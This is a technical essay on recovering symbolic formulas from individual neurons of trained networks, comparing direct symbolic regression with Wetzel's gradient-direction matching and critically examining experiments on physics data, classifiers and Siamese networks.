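Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with PySR on four force laws, examining two message components for each. PySR found the correct form in all eight cases for networks with two-component messages, and also for networks that started with 100 components and lost the least variable ones during training. For the unrestricted networks, it found the correct form in four of the eight cases, sometimes with one direction missing.

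For forces proportional to 1/r and 1/r², the recovered formulas lacked the mass of the receiving particle, so the messages were accelerations rather than forces. The linearity argument allows this, because F can depend on the receiving particle and the network can divide by its mass before or after the addition. Even a design that fixes the shape of φ may not fully determine which concept the neuron encodes.

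### The Kondo temperature

*Machine learning of Kondo physics using variational autoencoders and symbolic regression* (Miles, Carbone and colleagues, 2021) scores each formula by its correlation with the neuron's output, minus a small penalty for each node in the formula, instead of by its squared error. Rescaling or shifting a formula doesn't change its correlation, so the search doesn't have to include φ in the formula when φ is linear. For the neuron that outputs tanh(g/2), the bare concept has a larger squared error than a constant, but it would score well under this method because its squared correlation is 0.91 and it has only 7 nodes.

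The data were simulated spectra of a single magnetic impurity in a metal. Three quantities determined each spectrum: the repulsion U between two electrons on the impurity, the strength Γ of its coupling to the metal, and its energy level ε. A variational autoencoder compressed the spectra without seeing any of these. Its bottleneck had ten neurons, but a strong penalty on the latent values left only two active. The first was closely related to the Kondo temperature T, which sets the width of the central peak in the spectrum and satisfies

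log T = (π/2) · ε(ε + U)/(UΓ) + ½ log(UΓ/2)

The search consistently returned ε(ε + U)/(UΓ), the main term of this formula. This term's correlation with the neuron was 0.77, compared with 0.96 for the full log T. The search could not have found the other term, because Miles and colleagues had allowed only arithmetic operations on ratios of the three quantities. When they added the logarithm and used the original quantities, the search tended to recover the missing term, along with several unnecessary ones.

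The neuron's output is nearly linear in log T, so it is strongly curved as a function of T. Miles and colleagues attribute the logarithm to the way they prepared the data. They sampled low energies at evenly spaced logarithms, so multiplying T by a fixed factor moves the edge of the peak by a fixed distance. The correlation score works here because this preparation makes the encoding almost linear in log T, which has a simple formula. The score does not work in the same way if φ is curved for reasons that nobody can trace to the data.

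For the second neuron, the researchers expected (U + 2ε)/Γ, a measure of asymmetry, but the search returned ε/(U + Γ), which correlated better with the neuron. Because the network ordered very asymmetric spectra poorly, they limited the search to outputs between −0.5 and 0.5, where most of the data lay. The search then reliably returned the expected formula. The scatter at the extremes was a good reason for the restriction, but a researcher with no expected formula for comparison might well have accepted ε/(U + Γ).

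### What current applications assume

The software that Tan and colleagues released with their paper is also called *SymTorch*. It records the inputs and outputs of any part of a network and runs PySR on each output separately, so it performs direct symbolic regression. Whether its formulas reveal concepts depends on which part the user chooses.

A whole network's output is the easiest case for symbolic regression, because the training target fixes its scale. Tan and colleagues trained a network on ten temperature values and penalised it for violating the heat equation. PySR recovered the exact solution, exp(−π²αt) sin(πx), with constants correct to two decimal places. PySR failed on an ordinary network trained on the same ten values. Distortion probably doesn't explain that failure, because the ordinary network also predicted the temperatures much less accurately.

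Even an undistorted output can lead to a strange formula. Tan and colleagues asked a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to multiply pairs of three-digit numbers, and fitted formulas to its answers. PySR recommended

x₁ · (x₀ + 1/(1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀))

although the correct formula, x₀x₁, was also on the Pareto front. The same happened for addition and for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Tan and colleagues interpret the additional terms as systematic errors by the model. That is possible, but a flexible search can also use a sine to fit a few irregular mistakes, and only a test on new pairs of numbers could tell the two apart. For a hidden neuron, the additional terms could just as well be describing φ.

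Another experiment replaced three of the 28 feedforward blocks in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with formulas, after first compressing each block's 1,536 inputs to 32 principal components and its outputs to 8. Compression alone raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 10.62 to 13.73, and using the formulas raised it only slightly further, to 13.76. The formulas are therefore good substitutes for the compressed blocks. But a formula can predict a block's outputs without containing a readable concept, and the experiment gives no reason to think that any of these formulas contains one.

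Particle physicists use symbolic regression to interpret jet taggers, networks that identify which kind of particle started a jet, or spray of particles. In *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers*, Vent, Winterhalder and Plehn (2025) studied a tagger that represents each jet by 64 numbers. They compared the principal components of these numbers with known physical quantities, mainly by linear correlation. The first component had a correlation of 0.95 with the number of particles in the jet. When they added 12.3 times a measure of the variety of particle types to the particle count, the correlation rose to 0.96.

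In terms of R², this is an increase from about 0.90 to 0.92. A slight curve in the encoding could explain a difference of this size, as in the earlier example where a linear probe fit energy better than speed. Vent and colleagues also report mutual information as a non-linear check. They use symbolic regression to approximate the tagger's final output with compact formulas in the known quantities. Such a formula describes how the tagger classifies jets, but it doesn't identify what a hidden direction encodes.

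*Autoencoders for Symbolic Distillation of Black-Boxes* (Gu, 2026) fits formulas in two stages. A variational autoencoder first turns each jet into a fixed list of latent values. One set of formulas then approximates the tagger's decisions from these values, and another expresses the values in terms of known jet quantities. The second stage has to describe φ as well as the concept, and the autoencoder's penalty on its latent values can bend φ. Because the latent values come from the autoencoder rather than the tagger, their formulas explain the tagger only indirectly.

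Distortion also affects formulas for how a latent value changes over time. If a concept decays according to dg/dt = −g and the neuron outputs z = exp(g), then the output follows dz/dt = −z log z. Schönfeld, Beucler and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Prognostic Variables for AI Convective Parameterizations via Symbolic Distillation*, looked for such equations in an autoencoder that summarises past states of the atmosphere. They note that suitable building blocks for a distilled network are hard to guess because no physical theory suggests them. PySR was not competitive in a brief test.

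They dealt with this by changing the encoding. Before searching for equations, they trained a neural network to predict how the latent values would change, and used its R² to choose the autoencoder's settings. They argue that if a flexible network cannot predict the change, no formula will. With the chosen settings, linear equations retained most of the autoencoder's benefit. This works well for building a simpler climate model, but it doesn't help interpret an existing network, because its encoding is already fixed.

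### Searching for φ and g separately

Giving the search a template, f = φ(g(x)), with one tree for g and another for φ, partly fixes the problem because g then appears only once. When g is the concept x·x + v·v and φ is a cubic, the formula takes 20 nodes instead of 31. For the neuron that outputs (x + 0.1v)³, the exact formula shrinks from 17 nodes to 10, so it competes much better with the misleading 9-node formula.

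The template does not exclude the misleading formula, because φ can be the identity and g can be x·x·(x + 0.3v). The search also has to find φ and g together. A correct g combined with a poor φ has a large error, so the program may discard that g before finding a better φ.

One could avoid needing a formula for φ by fitting the best monotone curve for every candidate g, or more simply by scoring each candidate by the absolute value of its rank correlation with the neuron. The formula x + 0.1v would then get a perfect score with only 5 nodes. But x alone would already score about 0.995, so a little noise in the neuron's output could hide the contribution of v. Rank correlation also changes in small jumps as a constant varies, so the usual gradient-based methods can't adjust constants such as 0.1. Wetzel's method of matching gradient directions avoids these jumps and removes φ from the target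 before the search begins.

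## How matching gradient directions removes the distortion

The gradient of a function lists its slope with respect to each input variable. It points in the direction of fastest increase, and its length is the slope in that direction. An increasing distortion φ changes the length of a neuron's gradient but not its direction. Wetzel therefore searches for a formula whose gradient points the same way as the neuron's. Patel and Wetzel extend the method from classifiers to the hidden neurons of Siamese networks.

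### How φ cancels

If f(x) = φ(g(x)), the chain rule gives

∇f(x) = φ′(g(x)) ∇g(x).

For any one input, φ′(g(x)) is a single number, so the two gradients are parallel. If that number is positive, it disappears when we divide each gradient by its length:

∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖ = ∇g(x)/‖∇g(x)‖.

One neuron outputs g + g³, where g is the determinant of a 2×2 matrix A. Its distortion of g has slope 1 + 3g², and the gradient of g with respect to A₁₁, A₁₂, A₂₁ and A₂₂ is (A₂₂, −A₂₁, −A₁₂, A₁₁).

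| Matrix, row by row | ∇g | φ′(g) | ∇f |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), (3, 2) | (2, −3, −1, 2) | 4 | (8, −12, −4, 8) |
| (3, 1), (1, 1) | (1, −1, −1, 3) | 13 | (13, −13, −13, 39) |
| (2, 1), (1, 2) | (2, −1, −1, 2) | 28 | (56, −28, −28, 56) |

We can get only the last column from the network, but that is enough to find the direction of ∇g without knowing φ′. The trace's gradient is (1, 0, 0, 1) for every matrix, and it isn't parallel to ∇f in any row.

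Wetzel gives two definitions of the set of functions that encode the same concept as a function g. The first set contains every φ(g) where φ is invertible and has a continuous derivative. The second contains every function whose normalised gradient equals that of g at each input, or whose gradient is zero wherever that of g is. He calls each set an equivalence class, because any member can represent the whole set, and argues that the two sets are the same. The search uses the gradient definition, which doesn't involve φ.

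To score a candidate formula T, the method averages the squared difference between the two normalised gradients. For vectors of length one at an angle θ, that difference is 1 + 1 − 2cos θ, so the loss is

2 − 2 × (average cosine similarity).

It is 0 when the gradients point in the same direction everywhere, 2 when they are perpendicular and 4 when they are opposite. For small angles, it is roughly the square of the angle in radians.

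Suppose a neuron outputs tanh((x² + v²)/2), and the points (x, v) lie evenly in all directions around the origin.

| Candidate formula | Nodes | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 2 |
| a constant | 1 | 1 |
| x·x | 3 | 0.73 |
| x·x + v·v | 7 | 0 |
| −1·(x·x + v·v) | 9 | 4 |
| x·x·x·x + v·v·v·v | 15 | 0.06 |

A constant scores 1 because its gradient is zero and has no direction to normalise. When the search had to reproduce the neuron's values, x·x + v·v fitted far worse than a constant. When the search matches gradient directions instead, x·x + v·v has the lowest possible loss, so a longer formula cannot improve on it. The method ignores only the outermost function, so it can still distinguish a sum of squares from a sum of fourth powers, which has a small but positive loss in the last row.

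The method also penalizes the misleading formula x·x·(x + 0.3v), which explained 99.96% of the variance of the neuron that outputs (x + 0.1v)³. The formula's gradient loss is about 0.2, mainly because its gradient points roughly backwards for 5% of the inputs. The correct concept, x + 0.1v, has a loss of 0, but x alone has a loss of only 0.01 because its gradient is about 6 degrees off. If the network's gradients are off by much more than that, adding v will look like a small improvement on the Pareto front.

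### The three steps

The first step is to train the network as usual.

The second step is to choose a neuron and compute its gradient at many inputs. Automatic differentiation applies the chain rule through the layers to compute these gradients exactly, up to rounding error. This requires no labels or concept values, so a researcher can add inputs from outside the training set. Wetzel suggests sampling new points or slightly changing existing ones, though he did neither in his experiments. For a classifier, he takes the gradients of the function before the final sigmoid and discards every input to which the full classifier assigns a probability below 0.0001 or above 0.9999.

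The third step is a symbolic search with the gradient loss. The program computes each candidate tree's gradient at the same inputs, normalises it and compares it with the neuron's, so all the building blocks must be differentiable. Standard PySR fits one number per input, so Wetzel customised its backend to accept whole gradients and to differentiate the trees. The search again returns a Pareto front, containing formulas for T itself rather than for its gradient. He suggests removing formulas that violate physical units, for example by adding a length to a speed.

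Each input now gives a direction in n dimensions, which takes n − 1 numbers to describe, whereas direct symbolic regression gets one number per input. For a 3×3 matrix, that is eight numbers instead of one.

### Where the gradient almost vanishes

Dividing by the length works badly when the length is close to zero. The neuron that outputs tanh((x² + v²)/2) has the gradient

∇f = (1 − tanh²((x² + v²)/2)) · (x, v).

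At the point (0.3, 0.4), the gradient is about (0.30, 0.39), which normalises to (0.6, 0.8). At (3, 4), the direction is also (0.6, 0.8), but the raw gradient is only about (1.7, 2.2) × 10⁻¹⁰. In the 32-bit arithmetic that neural network software commonly uses, tanh(12.5) rounds to exactly 1. If the software computes the slope as 1 − tanh², the gradient becomes zero and its direction is lost.

Higher precision would fix the rounding but not the network's own errors. Suppose training leaves a small error in the neuron's output whose gradient has length 0.001. At (0.3, 0.4), this error gradient can turn the neuron's gradient by at most about a tenth of a degree. At (3, 4), it is millions of times longer than the true gradient, so the normalised gradient reflects the error rather than the concept. The loss still weights both points equally.

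For this reason Wetzel advises against sigmoid, softmax and tanh in hidden layers. ReLU doesn't saturate for positive inputs, but its slope jumps at zero, so the gradient of a ReLU network changes direction in steps. He recommends ELU, which has a continuous slope and flattens out only for negative inputs, more slowly than tanh does. At an input of −12.5, the slope of ELU is about 4 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 6 × 10⁻¹¹ for tanh.

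The filter on the classifier's probabilities deals with a related problem. Where the classifier is almost certain, the sigmoid is so flat that inputs barely affect training, so training doesn't keep f close to a function of the concept there.

Patel and Wetzel divide the network's gradient by its length plus a small constant ε. This barely affects gradients much longer than ε, but it shrinks much shorter ones to nearly zero instead of scaling them to length one. An input with such a short gradient adds about 1 to the loss for any candidate formula that isn't flat there, so it has little influence on which formula is chosen.

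### Do parallel gradients prove that f = φ(g)?

Wetzel's claim that the two equivalence classes are identical has exceptions in both directions, even when his assumptions about smoothness and the shape of the data region hold.

An invertible φ can have a slope of zero at some points, although Wetzel reasons that its slope is never zero. For example, g³ is invertible but has a slope of zero at g = 0, so the neuron's gradient vanishes there although the concept's doesn't. This does little harm in practice, because the search can skip those inputs.

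A decreasing φ reverses the gradient everywhere. For example, a neuron that outputs −g encodes g completely, but g gets the worst possible loss of 4 because the two gradients point in opposite directions. The search can return −g instead, which adds a node or two to the expression, and in Patel and Wetzel's experiments it did return the determinant with its sign reversed.

The converse, that matching directions imply f = φ(g), fails in a more important way. The proof writes ∇f = φ′(g(x))∇g and integrates both sides along a path from one input to another, which gives

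f(x₁) − f(x₀) = φ(g(x₁)) − φ(g(x₀)).

Matching gradient directions only implies that ∇f = λ(x)∇g for some positive λ(x). Two inputs with the same concept value could have different values of λ. Replacing λ(x) with φ′(g(x)) assumes that this can't happen, which is what the proof needs to establish.

Even with one variable, two functions f and g can have matching normalised gradients without f being a function of g. On the interval from −1 to 1, let g = x², and let f = x² for negative x and 2x² otherwise. Both have continuous derivatives, and both fall to the left of zero and rise to the right, so their normalised gradients agree wherever they are defined. But g is 1 at both ends of the interval, while f is 1 at the left end and 2 at the right. No function φ can satisfy f = φ(g), because it would have to map 1 to both 1 and 2.

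In one dimension a direction is only a plus or a minus sign, so it might seem that more variables would solve the problem. They don't. Consider a ball that can roll in two valleys separated by a hill, with the energy

E = v² + (x² − 1)².

The valleys have their lowest points at x = −1 and x = 1, and the top of the hill between them has an energy of 1. Let f equal E everywhere except in the right valley below the hilltop, where f = E − (1 − E)². The gradient of f in that valley is (3 − 2E)∇E. The factor 3 − 2E lies between 1 and 3, so the gradient of f points in the same direction as ∇E, and the two parts of f join at E = 1 without a jump or a kink. But a ball at rest at the bottom of either valley has zero energy, while f is 0 in the left valley and −1 in the right.

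Training could plausibly produce such a neuron. A ball with an energy below 1 never leaves its valley, so f stays constant along every trajectory, which is all a triplet loss requires of positive pairs. Giving the two valleys different outputs also lowers the loss, because it separates an anchor and a negative that have the same energy but lie in different valleys. A gradient search would return the energy with zero loss, without revealing that the neuron also encodes the valley.

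Events with a negative spacetime interval from the origin lie either in its future or in its past, and no continuous path connects the two groups while keeping the interval constant. If the training transformations never reverse time, a neuron can treat past and future differently.

In each case, the trouble comes from a level set that has several separate pieces. The repaired condition appears in work on approximating expensive simulations, by Bigoni, Marzouk and colleagues (2021), in *Nonlinear dimension reduction for surrogate modeling using gradient information*. They require that a smooth path within the level set connects any two inputs with the same value of g. Along such a path γ(t), g doesn't change, so its gradient is perpendicular to the direction of travel γ′(t). If ∇f is parallel to ∇g, then

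d/dt f(γ(t)) = ∇f · γ′(t) = 0,

and f doesn't change either. Inputs with the same g therefore have the same f, which means that f = φ(g) for some function φ. If the gradients also agree in sign, and the gradient of g vanishes at no more than a few values of g, then φ rises throughout and is invertible.

Weighted sums, such as the trace, always meet this condition when the data region is convex, because the straight line between any two points of a level set stays within that set. For polynomials, Bigoni and colleagues note that counting the pieces of a level set is a hard problem in algebraic geometry, and they don't check the condition in practice. Whether the condition holds can also depend on the range of the data. If all entries of a 2×2 matrix lie between −1 and 1, the matrices with a given determinant above 1 form four separate pieces, because A₁₁ and A₂₂ must have the same sign and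 A₁₂ and A₂₁ opposite signs. Without limits on the entries, they form a single piece.

Patel and Wetzel say that the search might return a formula that matches the true one only up to a "piecewise invertible transformation", but that they didn't observe this. A plot of the neuron's output against the retrieved formula would show whether this had happened. If f = φ(T), the points lie on one curve, but for the ball in two valleys, they lie on two separate branches wherever E is below 1.

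The exact theorem also requires exact agreement, which no trained network provides. Bigoni and colleagues have a result for approximate agreement, but for a different loss. Written for a single candidate T, it is

J(T) = E[‖∇f‖² sin²θ],

where θ is again the angle between the gradients of f and T. Under some assumptions, the best reconstruction of f from T has an average squared error of at most a constant times J(T), and the constant depends on the distribution of the data. Since J doesn't divide by the length of ∇f, flat regions count for almost nothing, which avoids the trouble at (3, 4). On the other hand, the slope of φ comes back as a weight, so the steepest parts of the encoding dominate the search. The normalised loss treats all inputs equally but comes without such a guarantee, since a small average angle could hide a large error where f is steep.

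### What the method cannot recover

The method discards φ, and with it the scale, the offset and any threshold. For the classifier whose boundary is the ellipse x₁² + 2x₂² = 1, it can find x₁² + 2x₂² but not the threshold of 1. Wetzel considers this a minor loss, because fitting a curve or a cut-off in one variable is easy once T is known. For a network trained on regression, he suggests searching for T with gradients and then for φ with ordinary symbolic regression, so that each search covers only one of them.

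Matching gradient directions can't identify a function of a single variable. The functions x, x³ and eˣ all have the normalised gradient +1 wherever their slope isn't zero, so the search can't distinguish them. This matters little when the neuron's output only rises, because x then carries the same information. It matters more for a function with peaks and valleys, because any other function that rises and falls in the same places fits equally well. A second variable removes most of this ambiguity. For example, the gradient of sin x + v is (cos x, 1), so its direction depends on the shape of the sine.

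The method also analyzes one neuron at a time, so it misses information spread over several, and Wetzel recommends it mainly for bottlenecks. Several neurons form a family of functions, which a single formula may not be enough to represent. *Gradient-based collective and structured nonlinear dimension reduction with quadratic surrogates* (2026) gives the example sin(x₁) + cos(y x₂), where each value of y defines a different function of x₁ and x₂. Each function depends on a single quantity, itself, but representing all of them takes at least two quantities. Their gradients at a given point have different directions, so no single ∇g can be parallel to them all.

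Matching gradients is also harder when the data don't fill the input space. Suppose every matrix in a data set is antisymmetric, so that A₂₁ = −A₁₂. The functions A₁₂, −A₂₁ and (A₁₂ − A₂₁)/2 are then equal on all the data, but their gradients with respect to A₁₂ and A₂₁ are (1, 0), (0, −1) and (½, −½). Training doesn't determine which of these functions the network computes, so the neuron's gradient may point partly in a direction unrelated to the concept. Projecting each gradient onto the directions in which the data vary would remove the difference, since all three functions change equally when A₁₂ rises and A₂₁ falls by the same amount. For images, finding those directions is hard.

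### Related uses of gradient directions

*AI Feynman 2.0* (Udrescu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) used the chain-rule argument to find formulas for data tables before it was applied to hidden neurons. Its program trains a network on a table and examines the network's gradients for ways to split the unknown formula f into simpler parts. One test looks for a simpler function h whose normalised gradient equals that of f up to sign. If the program finds one, it replaces all the variables with h and only has to solve for a function of one variable.

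Their score uses 1 − |cos θ| at each input, so it ignores the cosine's sign. This suits their purpose, but it would mislead someone interpreting a neuron. For example, g counts as a perfect match for a neuron that outputs g², although that output doesn't preserve the sign of g. With Wetzel's loss, g would score 2 on this neuron if positive and negative values of g were equally common. Taking the absolute value of the average cosine, instead of averaging the absolute values, would allow a decreasing φ without counting g as a match here.

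Two of the other tests in *AI Feynman 2.0* don't need a candidate formula, and both would work on a distorted neuron. The test for generalised symmetry checks whether some of the variables enter only through one combination. For a neuron that encodes the determinant, the slopes with respect to A₁₁ and A₂₂ are φ′·A₂₂ and φ′·A₁₁. Their normalised direction doesn't depend on the other two entries, so A₁₁ and A₂₂ must enter through a single quantity, which the program can then look for separately. The test for generalised additivity applies to functions of two variables and divides one slope by the other. For the neuron that outputs tanh((x² + v²)/2), the ratio is x/v, whatever the outer function. Since this is a function of x times a function of v, the test would identify the quantity inside the tanh as a sum of one term in x and one in v.

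Physicists face the same ambiguity with conserved quantities, because any function of a conserved quantity is also conserved. In *AI Poincaré 2.0*, Liu, Madhavan and Tegmark (2022) started from a system's equations of motion, which give the velocity of each state. A quantity H is conserved exactly when its gradient is perpendicular to that velocity, so they trained a network H to minimise the average squared cosine between the two. Normalising both vectors makes the loss independent of the scale of H. For a very weakly damped spring, the network learned a non-linear function of √(x² + p²), where x is position and p is momentum. They confirmed this with the same kind of plot, where the points fell on a curve.

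Gradients can also be used to count the distinct quantities. Liu and colleagues count conserved quantities as independent if their gradients are linearly independent at almost every state, so a quantity and its square don't count as two. An earlier paper, *AI Poincaré* (Liu and Tegmark, 2020), used only trajectories and relied on the fact that the gradients of the conserved quantities span the directions perpendicular to the surface on which a trajectory moves. Liu and colleagues' later program also searches for formulas, rejecting a candidate as soon as its cosine exceeds 10⁻⁴ at any of ten test points. It found formulas for 16 of 20 conservation laws. Unlike Wetzel's method, which needs only a trained network, it needs the equations of motion.

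Statisticians use gradients in a simpler way when the concept is a weighted sum. In a single-index model, f(x) = φ(w·x), every gradient equals φ′(w·x) times the same vector w. Average-derivative estimation averages the gradients, which gives w up to a constant factor without requiring φ to be known. It fails when positive and negative slopes cancel, for example if φ is the square and the data are symmetric around zero. The active subspace method, which Bigoni and colleagues describe as a close relative of their own, is also used to find weighted sums. It avoids the cancellation by averaging pairwise products of the gradient's entries.

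Neither method works for the energy x² + v², because its gradient points in a different direction at every angle, so there is no common w. For non-linear concepts, the comparison has to be made separately at each input. *Learning nonlinear level sets for dimensionality reduction in function approximation* (2019) does this with a flexible invertible map to new coordinates. The map is trained so that moving along most of these coordinates stays within a level set of f. The method produces coordinates rather than a formula.

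In *The Degeneracy Distillery*, Makinen, Bartlett and colleagues (2026) fix the scale of φ instead of discarding it. They study scientific models in which different parameter values produce nearly the same data, and look for the parameter combinations that the data can distinguish. Neural networks first estimate the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small change in the parameters alters the probability of the data. Another network then learns approximately flat coordinates, in which a step of length one has about the same effect everywhere. This sets the unit of distance, which a triplet loss does not, and leaves only an offset and a rotation (or reflection) undetermined. Symbolic regression then fits a formula to the values of each coordinate. One way they choose from the Pareto front is to replace the network's gradient with each formula's and keep the formula that changes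 the flatness least.

In one test, a heater's temperature depends only on voltage times current, V·I, with both between 1 and 2. The method returned a coordinate close to −0.6(V + I) + 6, which depends on the sum of V and I instead of their product. Over this range, the sum explains 98% of the variance of the product, so fitting values barely distinguishes them, but their gradient directions differ by up to 18 degrees. The two approaches could complement each other, but the flattening step needs a model that assigns probabilities to data, which a hidden neuron alone doesn't provide.

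## Experiments on classifiers and Siamese networks

Most of the experiments on single distorted neurons come from three studies, and Wetzel is an author of all three. In each, the researchers trained networks on simulated data with a known underlying formula, then tried to recover that formula from one neuron. They fitted polynomials to the neuron's output values in the earliest study and matched gradient directions in the two later ones.

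### Polynomial fits to the bottleneck

Wetzel and colleagues trained Siamese networks to decide whether two observations belong together. The observations were spacetime events seen by observers in relative motion, positions and velocities of a particle orbiting a fixed mass, or electric and magnetic fields measured by different observers. For the events and the orbits, they generated 50,000 matching pairs and shuffled the second members to get 50,000 non-matching pairs. For the fields, they used 200,000 pairs of each kind.

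After training, they fitted the bottleneck neuron's output with polynomials in the inputs, raising the degree until the fit stopped improving. For the orbits and the fields, they repeated the experiment with the first concept held constant, so that the network had to find another. The table gives R² on test data.

| Data | Concept | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacetime events | spacetime interval | 0.00 | 0.989 | 0.991 |
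| Orbits | angular momentum | 0.00 | 0.994 | 0.986 |
| Orbits, angular momentum fixed | energy | 0.01 | 0.908 | −0.036 |
| Fields | E·B | 0.00 | 0.990 | 0.995 |
| Fields, E·B fixed | \|E\|² − \|B\|² | 0.00 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

All these concepts except the energy are polynomials of degree two, and their encodings are close to linear. For the orbits, the fitted polynomial has the terms −403.71 xv_y and 402.44 yv_x, and no other coefficient exceeds 4.85 in magnitude. The polynomial is therefore almost exactly −403 times the angular momentum, xv_y − yv_x.

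A relationship can be visibly curved and still have an R² of 0.99. For example, if g is spread evenly between −1 and 1, a neuron that outputs g + g³/2 also has an R² of 0.99, although its slope is 2.5 times as large at the ends as in the middle. Wetzel and colleagues were aware of this, and in their appendix they justify treating the relationship as linear only for a small range of outputs.

The energy was harder to recover. When they fitted polynomials in position and velocity, no degree was clearly best and no terms stood out. They then compared the neuron's output with known conserved quantities and found that it correlated strongly with the energy, ½v² − 1/r, where v is the speed and r the distance from the central mass. Polynomials approximate 1/r poorly, so they added 1/r to the inputs and repeated the fit. The degree-two polynomial then contained the right terms, along with a multiple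 of the angular momentum, which was constant in these data, so it had no effect.

The polynomial fit failed here because it lacked the building block 1/r. Curvature in φ was not the main obstacle. The researchers identified 1/r by looking at the known formula for gravitational energy, and someone who had never seen that formula might not have thought to try it.

Even with 1/r, the fit explained only 91% of the variance. The energy is an exact degree-two polynomial in the extended inputs, so the other 9% must come from a curved φ, scatter in the network's output, or both. The degree-four fit reached 0.95 on the training data but did worse than a constant prediction on the test data, probably because terms such as 1/r⁴ become very large when a particle passes close to the centre.

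In another experiment, Wetzel and colleagues held the spacetime interval constant to see whether the network could find a different invariant. It classified only 57% of test pairs correctly, barely better than guessing. They take this as a hint that no other invariant exists, but warn that a network that is too weak would give the same result. Their transformations never reverse time, so for events with a negative interval, whether an event lies in the past or the future is also invariant. If the data had contained equal numbers of past and future events, a network could have reached 75% from this alone, because the two events are both past or both future in every matching pair but in only half of the other pairs. Either the fixed interval wasn't negative or the network didn't learn this invariant.

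### Six classifiers with one possible concept

Wetzel tested gradient matching on classifiers. For each of seven tasks, he drew 10,000 points from a range around the decision boundary and labelled them with a formula, adding 1% multiplicative noise. Every network had two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and one output neuron, whose value before the sigmoid he interpreted. The labels leave this neuron's scale almost as free as that of a bottleneck, even though it is an output rather than a hidden neuron. The symbolic search could use the four arithmetic operations, sine and the exponential in formulas of up to 30 nodes.

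For comparison, he ran symbolic classification, a search for a formula whose sign gives the class. It uses the labelled data but not the network. If y is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, the loss of a formula F at a point x is max(0, 1 − yF(x)), so a point adds to the loss only if F has the wrong sign there or is too close to zero. The search used the same building blocks and size limit as gradient matching.

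| Task | Rule for the labels | Symbolic classification | Gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁² + 2x₂² > 1 | correct | x₁² + 2x₂² |
| 2 | x₁² + 3x₁x₂ + 2x₂² > 5 | failed | −0.712x₁ + x₂ |
| 3 | x₁² + sin(x₂ + x₃) > 1 | correct | x₁² + sin(x₂ + x₃) |
| 4 | exp(x₁ − x₂) − πx₃ > 1 | correct | exp(x₁ − x₂) − 3.125x₃, after rescaling |
| 5 | x₁ exp(−½(x₂² + x₃²)) > 1/5 | failed | x₁ exp(−0.479(x₂² + x₃²)) |
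| 6 | x₁x₂/((x₃ − x₄)² + (x₅ − x₆)²) > 1 | failed | x₁x₂ − ((x₃ − x₄)² + (x₅ − x₆)²) |

Symbolic classification recovered three of the six formulas, along with nearly exact thresholds, which gradient matching cannot find. Gradient matching recovered the same three formulas and the one for task 5. These totals exclude the results for tasks 2 and 6, which Wetzel counts as very good approximations.

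In task 4, Wetzel says that one must divide the retrieved formula by 0.32 and square it to get the version in the table. The squaring is probably a mistake. The search presumably returned 0.32 exp(x₁ − x₂) − x₃, which only needs dividing by 0.32 to give exp(x₁ − x₂) − 3.125x₃. The search also had no square root operator, so it could not have returned a formula with a root that needed squaring.

In task 5, the correct formula lies on a flat part of the Pareto front, where longer formulas hardly reduce the loss. A researcher who didn't know the answer therefore couldn't have picked the correct formula by looking for the steepest drop in loss, although this would have worked in most of the other tasks.

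In Task 2, the search returned a linear formula for a quadratic concept. Wetzel argues that the formula is nearly correct, because dividing it by 0.712 and squaring gives x₁² + 2.81x₁x₂ + 1.97x₂². Squaring the formula as printed would make the middle term negative, so one of the signs must be a misprint. The true gradients suggest that the retrieved formula was 0.712x₁ + x₂.

The true concept has the gradient (2x₁ + 3x₂, 3x₁ + 4x₂). When both inputs are positive, the ratio of its components lies between 2/3 and 3/4. The gradient of 0.712x₁ + x₂ has the fixed ratio 0.712, so the two gradients never differ in direction by more than two degrees. For positive inputs, the concept is therefore very nearly a function of a weighted sum, and a search that penalizes long formulas will return the weighted sum.

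If both inputs are negative, the true gradient reverses direction, but the linear formula's gradient doesn't. With equal numbers of points on both sides, the linear formula would have a loss of about 2, worse than a constant, so the data presumably came mostly from one side. Data from a wider range would have ruled out the linear formula. The squaring step is invertible only if 0.712x₁ + x₂ keeps the same sign, so the two formulas encode the same concept on one side of the origin but not on the whole plane.

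In **Task 6**, the search returned a difference, but the rule for the labels contains a quotient. Wetzel suggests that the search found a Taylor approximation of the division, 1/(1 + x) ≈ 1 − x. This approximation would be accurate only where the numerator and denominator are both close to 1.

A simpler explanation is that the quotient a/b and the difference a − b have the same decision boundary in task 6, so they give every point the same label. The denominator b is a sum of squares and therefore positive, which means a/b exceeds 1 exactly when a − b exceeds 0. Away from the boundary, the quotient and the difference are different concepts. For example, changing a = 2 and b = 1 to a = 4 and b = 2 leaves the quotient at 2 but raises the difference from 1 to 2.

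Training on these labels does little to favor the quotient, which also grows without limit as b approaches zero and is therefore hard for a network to represent. The neuron may well encode the difference instead. If so, gradient matching found the right formula, and the result looks like a partial failure only because Wetzel compared it with the rule that generated the labels. A plot of the neuron's output against both formulas could settle this, but he shows such plots only for tasks 1 and 7.

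### A classifier with two possible concepts

Task 7 was designed to have more than one good solution. In one class, x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ are both greater than 1, and in the other, both are less than 1. Wetzel left out all points where only one of the products exceeds 1, so either product is enough to classify every point.

Symbolic classification used only x₁x₂, while gradient matching on the network returned x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. A plot of the neuron's output against this sum showed a very strong correlation, much stronger than with either product alone. This is the study's best evidence that gradient matching finds what the neuron encodes, because it compares the retrieved formula with the neuron itself.

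Wetzel concludes that replicating a network's output is different from interpreting it. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because symbolic classification was fitted to the labels, which many functions can reproduce. Direct symbolic regression is fitted to the neuron's output values, which depend on both products. It might have described the distortion badly, but leaving out x₃x₄ would have caused a large error.

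The same gap affects the comparison on the first six tasks. Wetzel offers several reasons why gradient matching did better there:

- Neural networks learn better than genetic searches and average out noise in the labels.
- Every data point supplies a gradient, whereas symbolic classification learns only from points near the boundary or on the wrong side of it.
- A symbolic classifier has to spend nodes on the threshold.

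Task 6 shows that the threshold can't be the whole explanation. The difference formula has a threshold of zero and takes 19 nodes, well within the limit of 30, but symbolic classification still found nothing useful. The other reasons are plausible, though none of them concerns φ. A search fitted to the neuron's output would also benefit from the network's training and receive a signal from every point. Without a comparison to such a search, we can't tell how much of the advantage comes from removing the distortion.

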